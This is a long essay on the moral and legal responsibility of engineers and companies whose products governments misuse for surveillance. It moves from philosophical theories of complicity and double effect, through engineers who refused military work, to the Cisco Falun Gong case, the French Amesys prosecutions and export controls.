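On the narrow view, developers are responsible only for the uses they intend. The philosopher John Forge, writing in the same volume, calls this the standard view and attributes it to the Oxford philosophers John Mackie, Peter Strawson and John Austin. It has some appeal. Our intentions are our reasons for acting, and an engineer who was responsible for everything strangers did with her work might never finish any project.

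Forge replies that we do hold people responsible for what they foresee. We can also include the foreseen effect in the engineer's reason for acting. She took the job to improve traffic, knowing that police might search the video for protesters, and that knowledge made no difference to her choice. Described that way, her choice is clearly something she might have to justify. Holding people responsible only for what they intend would also clear a manager who read a police request for footage of the march and approved it just to keep a customer happy.

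The doctrine of double effect also gives weight to intention, but it is stricter. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that private people must never kill intentionally and had to explain why they may kill an attacker in self-defence. His answer was that the defender intends to save a life and only foresees the death. Later Catholic thinkers developed this into four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect:

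1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

The traffic engineer meets the first three conditions. Counting cars is harmless, she does not want the arrests, and traffic improves without them. The fourth depends on how much good the system does and how likely and serious the police misuse is. Uniacke points out that fuller versions of the doctrine also require anyone who can get the good effect without the bad one to do so. If technicians could check the counts within an hour, the engineer has no good reason to keep the video for five days. San Diego's council had the same option when its lawyers said it could set the storage time to zero. The project could therefore be permissible under the doctrine even if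 storing the video is not.

Uniacke doubts that dual-use problems are typical cases of double effect, because the bad effect in typical cases is usually direct and almost certain, whereas police misuse is indirect and its probability is unknown. She also argues that, contrary to a common misreading, people who satisfy the conditions of double effect are still responsible for the bad effect, in the sense that they must take it seriously beforehand and be able to justify it afterwards.

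### The wide view

Forge defends a wider view, that scientists are responsible for what they foresee and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. He compares them to a railway guard. A guard who fails to notice an open carriage door is to blame, though a passenger would not be, because checking the doors is the guard's job. Forge argues that scientists have a similar duty to look ahead because their work affects people so deeply.

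In *The Responsible Scientist*, a review of Forge's 2008 book of that name, Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir describe his argument that the outcomes of research are at least sometimes predictable, since scientists who apply for patents have to foresee applications. For Forge, responsibility depends on whether someone in the scientist's position could have known the outcome. Newton could not have foreseen the uses of gravitation theory, but on the eve of the Second World War the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish data that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, which Forge considers irresponsible.

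The traffic engineer is in a much better position than Newton. She can ask whether the system keeps records that identify people, and whether a statute bars the police from accessing them. In San Diego, Singapore and Germany, the answers predicted police access fairly well, and she could get them from a design document and a lawyer. In 2016 she might have missed the problem without being very careless. Ten years later, with San Diego's history in the newspapers, she would be negligent not to ask.

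Forge also says scientists should justify dual-use research as if the bad use were its main object, and may count a good use in its favour only if it prevents harm. Fewer road deaths would therefore help to justify the cameras, but shorter queues would not. This seems too strict for ordinary engineering, where much useful work saves people time and money. Forge was also writing mainly about weapons, so applying his standard to a video archive requires further argument.

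Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir object that Forge judges scientists as isolated individuals and neglects institutions and power. People compete for resources, superiors set objectives, and someone may conceal information. A manager may have chosen the five-day storage, and a salesperson may have promised police access without telling the engineers. In that case the wide view still applies, but the manager and the salesperson should bear most of the responsibility, since they were in the best position to know.

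The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a wider standard of responsibility. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper on AI hacking tools, explains that he would by default assign full responsibility to everyone who causally contributes to a harmful outcome, whatever they intended, though good reasons can override the default. The paper notes that the main difficulty arises when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, because blaming the toolmaker then means retroactively assigning responsibility for something the toolmaker had no way of preventing at the time. Forge's view avoids this problem because it includes a test of what people could have known.

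### Complicity

The narrow and wide views both concern whether the engineer is responsible for an outcome, while theories of complicity concern whether she has become part of someone else's wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to another person's wrongdoing that is at least potentially causal. People who jointly commit the wrong are each fully responsible for it, which is more than complicity. Involvement that has no causal effect falls short of complicity.

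In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Reagle applies these categories to surveillance. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not be blameworthy. Consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers. The traffic engineer is closer to the researcher, but would be more like the consultants if she adapted her software to pick out marchers.

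Lepora and Goodin also offer a formula for a contributor's blame. As Reagle presents it,

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S),

where R is how responsible the person is (whether she acted freely and knew what she was contributing to), B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much she contributed, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose the engineer half suspected what police would do, so that R = 0.5, B = 0.8, C = 0.2 and S = 0. Her blame is 0.08. A colleague who exports the video for police, knowing why they want it and half hoping they succeed, might have R = 1, B = 0.8, C = 0.5 and S = 0.5, which gives 0.9. Nobody can really measure these things, but the formula makes the structure clear. Someone who acted under complete coercion gets no blame, while a free and informed contributor gets some even without sharing the purpose.

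The formula's second term oddly leaves out how bad the wrong is, so someone who fully shares the purpose of a petty theft gets as much blame from that term as someone who fully shares the purpose of a massacre. The role of knowledge is also awkward, because if only actual knowledge counted, the engineer could protect herself by never asking about the police. Reagle partly avoids this problem by including people who should have known in the general category of complicity.

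The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz emphasises participation instead. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains that the crews still have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not. On Kutz's principle, people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference each made.

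This principle probably doesn't cover the traffic engineer at first, because she meant to join a traffic project. Lawson (2013) would extend it to people who knowingly participate in a collective harm. That would include her if she kept maintaining the system after learning that police were using the video against marchers.

### When officials make the decision

The engineer's first defence is that police officers freely chose to act, so her work does not make her responsible for the arrests. This is partly right, since the officers are the main wrongdoers and she is at most an accomplice.

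But the defence does not clear her completely. Uniacke argues that we are accountable for another person's later act if we could reasonably foresee it and we gave that person the means or the opportunity. A bartender who keeps serving someone who will drive home meets both conditions, even though the drinker freely decides to drive. The traffic engineer supplied the means, so she also meets both conditions if she could have expected the police request. If her system had stored only counts, police would have learned nothing from it about the march.

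Uniacke adds that people who provide the means of harm have a stronger duty to prevent it than bystanders do. So the engineer should at least warn the city about the stored video and argue for deleting it.

The later decision to misuse a system is the strongest defence when it would be surprising. An engineer on the German toll system could say that the toll act barred police from the data, so they would have had to break the law or get parliament to change it. In San Diego, the ordinance listed public safety as a purpose, and police only had to ask. More obstacles between the system and the misuse make the misuse less foreseeable and the defence stronger.

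Ordinary people seem to hold developers responsible even when a user made the harmful choice. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer who had not intended the harm similarly to a user who had. The researchers suggest that people expect developers to know more about the risks. But both the developer and the user had broken a norm, so the result may not apply to a developer who took reasonable care.

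### If someone else would build it

The engineer's second defence is that the city would have its system with or without her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that police will misuse it, causing a harm of size 1,000, and a 90% chance that the company would replace her with someone who would do the same work. If nobody replaced her, the project would fail. Then

expected harm if she takes the job = 0.10 × 1,000 = 100,

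expected harm if she refuses = 0.90 × 100 = 90.

Her expected contribution is the difference, 10 rather than 100. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas examines expected-value reasoning and accepts this kind of comparison. If someone else might produce the same thing, the researcher is choosing between two gambles, and refusing does not remove the risk.

The same discount applies to the benefits. Suppose the system also prevents crashes, a benefit of 150 on the same scale. If she were irreplaceable, taking the job would do 150 − 100 = 50 of net good. With a 90% chance that someone else would otherwise fill it, taking the job does 15 − 10 = 5. If the benefit were only 60, the net results would be −40 and −4. Being replaceable reduces the effect of her choice, but it cannot turn a harmful project into a good one. However, a modest private gain, such as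 a better salary, can more easily outweigh the smaller harm.

The calculation also assumes that her replacement would behave exactly as she would. Suppose that she would argue for deleting the video at once, which would cut the chance of misuse from 10% to 1%, while a replacement would not bother. If q is the probability that she wins the argument, the expected harm with her in the job is

100 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 100 − 90q.

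This is lower than 90 whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. An engineer with a modest chance of changing the design may therefore prevent more harm by taking the job than by refusing it. Refusing prevents more harm if her replacement would be more careful than she is.

Kutz would reject the discount because it addresses a different question. If every engineer were certain to be replaced, the discount would put each one's contribution at zero, even though together they had built a system that did real harm. A member of a Dresden bomber crew could likewise claim to have contributed nothing. In a reply to the legal philosopher John Gardner, Kutz observes that accomplices often take part in wrongs that would have happened without them, whereas Gardner thinks that nobody can take part in a wrong without making some difference to it.

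Lepora and Goodin take a position in between. They compare a sniper who kills the target with a back-up sniper who never needs to fire. The back-up is "potentially essential" because the murder could have depended on him if the first shot had missed. A replaceable engineer is potentially essential in the same sense. Her contribution is less central than that of an irreplaceable engineer, so she is somewhat less to blame, but their account does not imply that a 90% chance of being replaced removes 90% of her blame.

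The calculation is useful for judging whether refusing will help the marchers, but much less useful for judging whether she shares the blame for what happens to them. She may be complicit and still be right to take the job. Lepora and Goodin, writing partly about humanitarian aid, consider people who supply a warlord because others would otherwise starve. Reagle explains that such people may be choosing the lesser evil, but they should admit that it is an evil and not claim that their good intentions make it harmless.

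Benefits can justify taking part if they are large enough, but the engineer still bears some responsibility for the harm. In an example from Thomas Douglas, a virus study has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 people and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. The vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack, but the expected result is 2,500 lives saved and 5,000 lost, a net loss of 2,500. Douglas warns that such estimates are uncertain and often self-serving. An engineer who wants the job will probably find it easy to believe that the risk is 1% and that someone else would do the work if she refused. It also matters who benefits, because safer roads for drivers do not compensate a protester who is jailed.

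### Engineers who refused

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers has refused military funding for most of his career. After finishing a doctorate at MIT on how people form mental maps of their surroundings, he spent 1977–78 on a DARPA-funded fellowship. According to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*, he discovered that this work mainly interested military agencies that wanted intelligent cruise missiles. He decided he did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

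Kuipers refuses even harmless military projects. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that a testimony "has to be clear and visible to be useful". He does not condemn people who accept military funding, but he wants to show that a computer scientist can succeed without it. The replacement argument has little force against this kind of refusal, because even if the Pentagon funds somebody else, students can still see that he built a career and headed a large department without its money. But one eminent professor's career does not show how many others could do the same, and his refusal does not keep missile designers from using the methods he publishes.

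Liz O'Sullivan left the AI company Clarifai in 2019 over autonomous weapons. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she describes asking the chief executive to sign a pledge against them. He called a companywide meeting and said he was willing to sell such technology to the American government. Clarifai was also working on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon described the work as counting things, but O'Sullivan thought it might become a targeting system for autonomous drones, and wrote that a tech worker had "absolutely no way" to tell.

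If that is right, it weakens the claim that engineers should foresee the uses of their work, but it doesn't mean they can ignore the risk. An engineer who cannot find out what a system is for can still decide that the possible uses are too serious to accept. O'Sullivan's concern proved partly correct. By 2024 American forces were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes, though people still approved the strikes.

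Maven is also good evidence for the replacement argument. Google's employees persuaded the company to give up its Maven contract, but according to O'Sullivan, Microsoft and Amazon were working on the project by 2019. A larger refusal might have a bigger effect. In 2020, more than 100 roboticists pledged not to do research with police or immigration agencies. If such a pledge cut the chance of replacement from 90% to 60%, the effect of one engineer's refusal in the worked example would rise from 10 to 40.

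### The case for taking the work

In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) defends accepting money from the American military, which approached her in 2008 about funding for research on cultural variation. Bryson, an AI researcher, believed that military planners had made mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq that led to many deaths, and that they might have avoided some of these mistakes if they had understood how differently people in other cultures could behave. When a colleague asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb fell, she answered that her AI software was already free online, so she might already be doing that.

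That answer raises a difficulty for anyone who refuses military money but publishes useful results. Nearly all useful work can do harm if misused, so its funding source is an unreliable guide to its effects. Even so, Bryson took a job in England largely because she was unwilling to seek American money for battlefield robotics, which she did not think would make the world safer. She also concedes that military funding may distort which subjects universities study.

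She argues more broadly that a society has to be able to protect itself, and that potential attackers are less likely to attack if they expect to lose more than they would gain. If Ukraine's engineers had refused to work on drones, for example, the Russian army would still have had its own. *Make Robots, Not War* suggests that many American scientists accept military work because they agree that the country faces dangerous enemies, and adds that new military technology has also reduced civilian deaths. Advocates of autonomous robots argue, much as Heller does, that machines should make fewer mistakes than soldiers, though a speaker quoted in Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* expected robots to make poor decisions too.

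The case for public work such as the traffic project is stronger, because it does not depend on a threat from abroad. Traffic cameras can make roads safer, and even San Diego's police mostly used the city's streetlight cameras against serious crime. An engineer who refuses to help gives up some of these benefits along with the risk. She may also have less right than an elected council to decide whether a city should have cameras, and if all the conscientious engineers refuse, the council will have to rely on people who think less about misuse.

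These arguments are strongest when the engineer knows what the customer plans to do and has some influence over the design. She can then insist on immediate deletion, or at least make sure the council understands what it is buying. The arguments are much weaker for someone in O'Sullivan's position, who could not find out the purpose and whose chief executive had already rejected her request. An engineer who takes a job to improve it should probably decide in advance what would make her leave, because she will find it harder to judge this fairly once she depends on the salary.

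### Search and rescue as a justification

Researchers can also mislead themselves and others about what their work is for. Jackson and Scott (2026), in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, use the word "sidepromising" for developing harmful technology while presenting it in terms of hypothetical benefits. Their main example is search and rescue, a phrase that appeared in 155 papers at a leading robotics conference over 20 years and in about 192 publications from a conference on human-robot interaction. Only a handful of projects built robots that could carry a person to safety. Most of the work they criticise concerns searching, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone hiding from the police.

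One set of training images for rescue drones includes people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott accept that a flood victim might end up under a car, but think such a person is at least as likely to be hiding from the drone. They also cite a drone manufacturer's records, in which the total number of people rescued with the help of drones is about the number that drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone.

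These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The robotics conference publishes more than a thousand papers in a typical recent year, so 155 over two decades is a small share. Some of those papers mention rescue only in passing, as Jackson and Scott acknowledge. The strikes in Pakistan used large military aircraft, so they are little guide to what police or armies will do with software for small rescue drones. But the examples do show that some researchers name the attractive use and leave out an equally obvious harmful one. Under the wide view this is a failing, because researchers who can imagine their work being used in a rescue ten years from now can also imagine it being used in a manhunt.

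Jackson and Scott suggest that journals tell reviewers not to take promised benefits at face value. More unusually, they would require authors to revisit their promises. Someone who writes that a robot will be useful for rescue would have perhaps eight years to cite evidence of it, or the publisher would remove the claim or add a note that the promised use had not happened. American authors could also submit yearly freedom-of-information requests about government use of their work. This would supply some of the evidence about actual use that most of the debate lacks, though police and military agencies could withhold the most important records. The traffic engineer's company could similarly publish, after two years, how much the queues had shortened and how often police had asked for video.

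### Open robotics research

Engineers who publish their designs give up most of their control over who uses them. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) gives several examples. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, free flight-control software, in drones that crash into their targets. Islamic State has used open-source software with commercial drones for attacks. The Robot Operating System, which its developers intended for civilian robots, now has a military version. Openness also lets poorer laboratories take part, helps researchers check one another's results and speeds up progress, and Righetti and Boulanin think closing the field indiscriminately would be very damaging.

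They recommend judging each release by how easily someone could misuse it and how much harm would follow. A theoretical paper needs much more work before anyone can do harm with it, whereas tested and documented software may be ready to use. Their example risk matrix multiplies scores from 1 to 3 for likelihood and severity. An unlikely but very severe misuse gets 1 × 3 = 3, which is "medium" in the grid but "low" in the accompanying key. With the traffic system, a search for protesters might be rare but severe, and a "low" rating may mean that nobody does anything about it.

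Righetti and Boulanin make four proposals for the field:

- **Education:** universities would teach misuse and security within ordinary robotics courses, so that students do not see ethics as a separate subject.
- **Risk assessment:** funders could require it, and journals and conferences could review it and give prizes for it.
- **Moderation:** conferences and paper archives would screen high-risk work, and some code would be available only to people who identify themselves and state what they want it for. The field would also keep a record of real misuse.
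- **Red lines:** researchers would agree on uses they will not support and write them into licences, as some robot companies already do in their pledges against weaponising general-purpose robots.

The first two would require fairly few resources and would make it harder for engineers to claim they never considered misuse. The record of real cases would also help, because it could replace guesses about likelihood with evidence. Moderation is more difficult because somebody has to decide which work is dangerous, and because code can't be withdrawn once people have copied it. Righetti and Boulanin also worry that companies or governments might use the rules as an excuse to keep research to themselves.

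Identity checks are better suited to stopping terrorists than to preventing repression. A police department that asks for tracking software can prove who it is and truthfully give "public safety" as its purpose. A developer worried about the surveillance of protesters would do better to leave face search and long-term storage out of the published version, so that a department that wanted them would have to build them itself.

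## Legal liability and export controls for suppliers

When victims of repression sue the company that sold the equipment, or prosecutors charge it, courts have to consider what the company intended and foresaw. The company has rarely arrested or tortured anyone itself, so it is usually accused of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly or purposely helping someone else commit a wrong. The accuser has to show that the company helped enough and that it had the required state of mind. Export controls let officials stop a sale before the system leaves the country.

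### Three tests for the same sale

Suppose a company sells an interior ministry software that searches the country's internet traffic for particular people. Police use it to find members of a banned religious group, whom they detain and torture. Newspapers had reported such torture for years. The company made the sale because it wanted the contract, and nobody there wanted the torture to happen.

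Under a purpose test, the company is liable only if it meant to help the ministry commit the wrong. Under a knowledge test, it is liable if it knew that its software would help, or very likely would. Under a "should have known" test, it is liable if a reasonable company would have found this out, even if this one never looked.

| What the company did | Purpose | Knowledge | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
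| Never asked what happens to the people the police find | Not liable | Liable only if the torture was common knowledge | Liable |
| Knew about the torture and sold its standard product | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Knew about the torture and built a special search for the group to win the contract | Courts disagree | Liable | Liable |

The choice of test matters most in the second row. Under a purpose test, nearly every seller who cares only about money avoids liability, much as they avoid blame under the narrow view of moral responsibility. A "should have known" test also covers careless companies, but it could make a supplier of ordinary office routers responsible for investigating every customer. International law uses such a test for military commanders who fail to stop their subordinates from committing torture. But suppliers, unlike commanders, cannot give the torturers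 orders, which is a good reason to require more than carelessness before holding a supplier liable.

### The allegations against Cisco

The leading American case concerns the Golden Shield, the Chinese police project that Xu linked to more arrests of activists. In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the Californian networking company Cisco and two of its executives. The plaintiffs are thirteen Chinese nationals and one American. They say Chinese authorities identified them through the Golden Shield, then detained and abused them. Two are suing on behalf of relatives, one who disappeared and one who died of a beating in detention.

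*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. Chinese engineers allegedly could not build the system themselves, so the Communist Party and the police turned to Western companies. Cisco won contracts from 2001 to design much of it. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong, to identify individual believers. They also allegedly connected databases on believers' families, contacts and past interrogations for police across China to use. Cisco then allegedly kept the signatures up to date and trained agents of Office 610, the Party body in charge of suppressing the movement.

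Much of the complaint concerns what Cisco knew. One Cisco presentation allegedly listed *douzheng*, a Party term that the plaintiffs say refers to campaigns of persecution and torture, among the project's key purposes. Shareholder resolutions raised human rights concerns in seven of the years between 2002 and 2010, and the State Department had reported on the torture of believers since 1999.

Cisco denies the allegations and has said that it sold China the same equipment it sold elsewhere, without customising it for repression. When a Cisco slide that mentioned combating Falun Gong leaked in 2008, the company's general counsel told a Senate hearing that the slide repeated the Chinese government's goals, not Cisco's. Even if that is true, the slide could hurt Cisco's defence because it shows that the company knew about the government's goal. It is weaker evidence that Cisco knew about torture,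 and weaker still that Cisco wanted it.

No court has tested this evidence. A district court dismissed the suit in 2014, before trial, and the appeal judges had to assume the allegations were true.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of the case. The court held that a helper is liable if it knowingly assisted the crime and its assistance had a "substantial effect" on it.

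Cisco argued that police could have used its tools lawfully. The judges replied that many things that help criminals also have lawful uses. After the Second World War, a British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy of selling poison gas to the SS, although the gas was also a legal product for killing lice. Another tribunal acquitted defendants over similar sales because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants knew what the gas was for. More recently, a court convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, of aiding atrocities in Sierra Leone, partly by supplying satellite phones and radio operators. On this view, liability depends on how the buyers used the help and what the supplier knew.

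The timing of the sale also counted against Cisco. The plaintiffs allege that China could not build the system itself at the time, and if so, Cisco's help made more difference. Whether someone else would have supplied the same thing therefore has some legal weight.

American courts disagreed about what state of mind makes a supplier liable for aiding a crime. Two appeals courts had required purpose, relying on the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The Ninth Circuit considered that wording a political compromise and followed the many war crimes tribunals that had required only knowledge. It added in a footnote that the allegations against Cisco would probably satisfy a purpose test as well. Cisco had allegedly tailored its product to the persecution to win lucrative contracts, and earlier Ninth Circuit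 cases had treated supporting and benefiting from a crime as enough. The other two courts required that a defendant aim to advance the violation itself, so a company interested only in the fee might meet the Ninth Circuit's purpose test but not theirs.

The court rejected some of the claims against the two executives because their alleged actions had too little connection with the United States, but it let the American plaintiff sue them under a separate statute on torture. Judge Morgan Christen agreed about the torture statute but would have dismissed the other claims. She reasoned that a verdict against Cisco would require an American court to find that China's ruling party and police had broken international law, and that such a finding could seriously damage relations with China.

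### The Supreme Court's decision

Cisco's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Alien Tort Statute allows suits for aiding and abetting, whether knowledge is enough for liability, and whether the Torture Victim Protection Act allows aiding-and-abetting suits. The order accepting the case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), took up the first and third questions but not the second, so the Court did not decide whether liability requires purpose or only knowledge.

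The main statute, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations", but it doesn't define any rights to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court said that judges could, with great caution, recognise a few new ones. A plaintiff had to show that nations clearly accepted the rule in question, and that it would be wise for a court to act without Congress.

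On 23 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ended that possibility in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the job of creating a right to sue belongs to Congress, and that these suits almost always affect foreign policy. In recent cases on other kinds of claim, the Court had held that judges may not create a right to sue if there is even one sound reason to defer to Congress. Barrett concluded that there will always be such a reason under the 1789 statute. The majority left in place the three offences familiar to eighteenth-century lawyers, which are piracy, violating the rights of ambassadors, and violating safe conducts (official promises of safe passage). Since the plaintiffs had no right to sue for torture or detention under the statute, they could not sue Cisco for aiding either.

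The second statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, does create a right to sue anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett read "subjects" to mean causing someone to undergo torture, whereas an accomplice may be one or more steps removed. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed that the word does not cover accomplices, but they rejected Barrett's view that the absence of the words "aiding and abetting" settled the question. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from the result under the torture statute, making that vote 8–1. The vote on the Alien Tort Statute was 6–3.

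Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She saw no reason why judges may recognise suits over piracy without express permission from Congress but may not do so for genocide. She also doubted that this case threatened relations with China. Congress and several administrations had already condemned the treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not filed anything in the case, though it had objected to an earlier suit against Chinese officials. She did not see a flood of litigation either, since one study had found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, and 52 had succeeded. The majority replied that many others had ended in settlements, some worth millions of dollars.

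The dissent is more convincing about this suit. Foreign-policy risks vary by case, and a judge could have dismissed the dangerous cases, as Christen wanted to do here. The majority's strongest point is that Congress left accomplices out of its law on torture, though Sotomayor could answer that Congress had also left *Sosa* in place for 22 years.

The Supreme Court ruled on who may create a right to sue in American courts. It did not decide whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs describe or knew about the torture, so the ruling did not clear Cisco of wrongdoing. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting these abuses.

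### Remaining routes in the United States

Three weeks after the Cisco decision, the military contractor CACI (2026) argued in an appeal brief that the ruling also barred the claims of three Iraqis over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. A jury had ordered CACI to pay them $42 million in 2024.

Congress could still pass a law making companies liable for helping foreign governments commit torture, and specify whether liability requires knowledge or purpose. The torture statute still covers people who order torture, but suppliers would rarely do that.

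Anti-hacking laws also apply to some products. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group for hacking its users, and in 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The case depended on NSO's intrusion into another company's service, so a similar suit would fail against a company that sells a ministry cameras and a database without hacking anyone.

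### The French prosecutions

France has gone further than the United States because its prosecutors can charge companies with complicity in torture abroad. In a 2021 case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court also ruled that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know about the crimes but does not need to share the perpetrators' aims.

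The first surveillance case concerns Amesys, a French company that sold an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya in 2007. The litigation began in October 2011 with a complaint by two human rights groups, the FIDH and the French League for Human Rights, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. The same groups complained in November 2017 about a 2014 sale to Egypt by Nexa Technologies, the company that Amesys had become. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* cites a report in the magazine *Télérama* that the company had changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt, and that the French state had not objected.

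In June 2021 investigating judges charged the former head of Amesys with complicity in torture in Libya. They charged three current and former Nexa executives with complicity in torture and forced disappearances in Egypt (Elzas 2021, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*). They also extended the investigation to sales to Saudi Arabia, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt & Libya*.

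The most recent reported ruling in the Libyan case was in November 2022. FIDH's *France* (2022) reports that the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives but cancelled those against two employees. Such charges mean that judges saw enough evidence to continue investigating, not that they found anyone guilty. It is less clear what happened later in the Egyptian case, and some of the 2021 charges may no longer stand. Neither case is known to have produced a conviction, fifteen years after the first complaint.

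The French cases show that a supplier can face criminal charges over a government's use of its product, even when officials did not block the sale. They are much weaker evidence that the risk of prosecution deters other suppliers, because an executive considering a sale today would weigh a lucrative contract against a small chance of a trial in the 2040s.

### Control lists

Export controls can work faster, but only for the products they cover. The main international list for surveillance equipment comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on the items and then issue or refuse licences under their own laws. In 2013 they added certain systems for monitoring internet traffic, the kind of product at issue in the Libyan case. An exporter of a listed item needs a licence whatever it knows about the buyer.

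SIPRI's paper on civilian technology explains why facial recognition is still missing from Wassenaar's control list. Wassenaar's guidelines advise against listing goods in general commercial use, and the software that searches a crowd is closely related to the software that unlocks a phone. A new entry also needs the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia, which has reportedly blocked several entries since it invaded Ukraine. Wassenaar encourages members to control unlisted items only for military use in countries under an arms embargo. A police force that wants to identify demonstrators usually meets neither condition.

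A foreign police force can use face-recognition software on a supplier's servers without downloading it. Governments disagree about whether the export happens when the supplier uploads the software, gives the customer access, or lets the customer download it.

Countries can add their own export controls, and the United States has restricted exports of crime-control equipment on human rights grounds since the 1970s. The Ninth Circuit noted that those rules did not cover the networking equipment in the Cisco case. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed controls on facial recognition designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. The comment period ended that September, and a year later SIPRI found no sign that the department had adopted the controls.

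The European Union can also control exports without Russia's consent. In November 2025 it added quantum computers and other items to its own control list after members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had failed to agree on them. It could do the same for crowd-scanning software if its member states wanted to.

### The EU rule for unlisted surveillance items

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a rule for surveillance products that are not on any list. It applies when a product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Suppose that the internet-search software in the earlier example falls just outside the technical definition on the list. The rule then works as follows:

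1. The product has to be a "cyber-surveillance item", specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems. The internet-search software qualifies.
2. If the national export authority tells the company that the software may be intended for repression, the company needs a licence.
3. If the authority has said nothing, but the company's own checks have made it aware that the ministry intends such a use, the company has to notify the authority. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.
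4. If the company only has grounds for suspicion, it needs a licence only where its own country has passed a law to that effect.

Under EU guidelines from October 2024, a company is aware of an intended misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, and knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. An email from the ministry asking for help finding the banned group would make the company aware. Newspaper reports that the ministry tortures prisoners might not, because they don't show how the ministry intends to use this software.

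The third step is thus close to the knowledge test in court, and it has a similar weakness, because a company that asks few questions learns little that it would have to report. The guidelines expect exporters to investigate, but an authority would have difficulty proving what a company would have found. It would make more sense for every member state to require a licence on suspicion, because a mistaken suspicion before a sale would mean some paperwork and a delay for an innocent company, whereas a wrong verdict in a torture case could ruin it.

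The first step excludes even more, because the guidelines require a product to be designed mainly for covert surveillance and expressly exclude surveillance cameras. SIPRI concludes that the rule does not apply to facial recognition that uses images from openly installed cameras, though it might apply to software that searches for faces in data taken from telecommunication systems. The European Commission had proposed including biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies, but dropped the idea after companies and member states objected.

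The distinction between open and covert surveillance fits facial recognition badly. A demonstrator can see a camera on a lamp post, but not whether software is comparing her face with a list of opposition members. European companies could therefore sell a system much like the one Georgian police use on crowds without this rule applying. There was a reasonable case for leaving cameras out, since shops, banks and railway stations all buy them. A narrower control could cover software that searches live crowds for people on a watchlist and exempt ordinary cameras, much as the American proposal would have done.

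For products outside export controls, SIPRI recommends human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for the harm its business might do and tries to prevent it. United Nations and OECD guidelines call for this but are not binding. An EU directive makes due diligence compulsory for some companies, but it exempts the distribution of export-controlled products once the government has authorised the export. Arms companies have argued that the state granting a licence is responsible for judging the human rights risk. Some governments reject this and say that a company has to keep checking even after it receives a licence. SIPRI also suggests that governments make research funding for dual-use products conditional on due diligence, which would make companies consider these risks long before they have anything to export.

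### Refusals and diverted sales

In *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, Halim (2026) argues that weak EU controls leave the trade with the Middle East and North Africa largely unchecked. The few available figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. In 2017, journalists led by the Dutch news site De Correspondent reported that EU governments had approved 317 exports of surveillance technology since 2014 and refused 14, or about 4%, though some large exporting countries did not supply data. The count predates the 2021 regulation, so it cannot show whether that regulation has changed anything.

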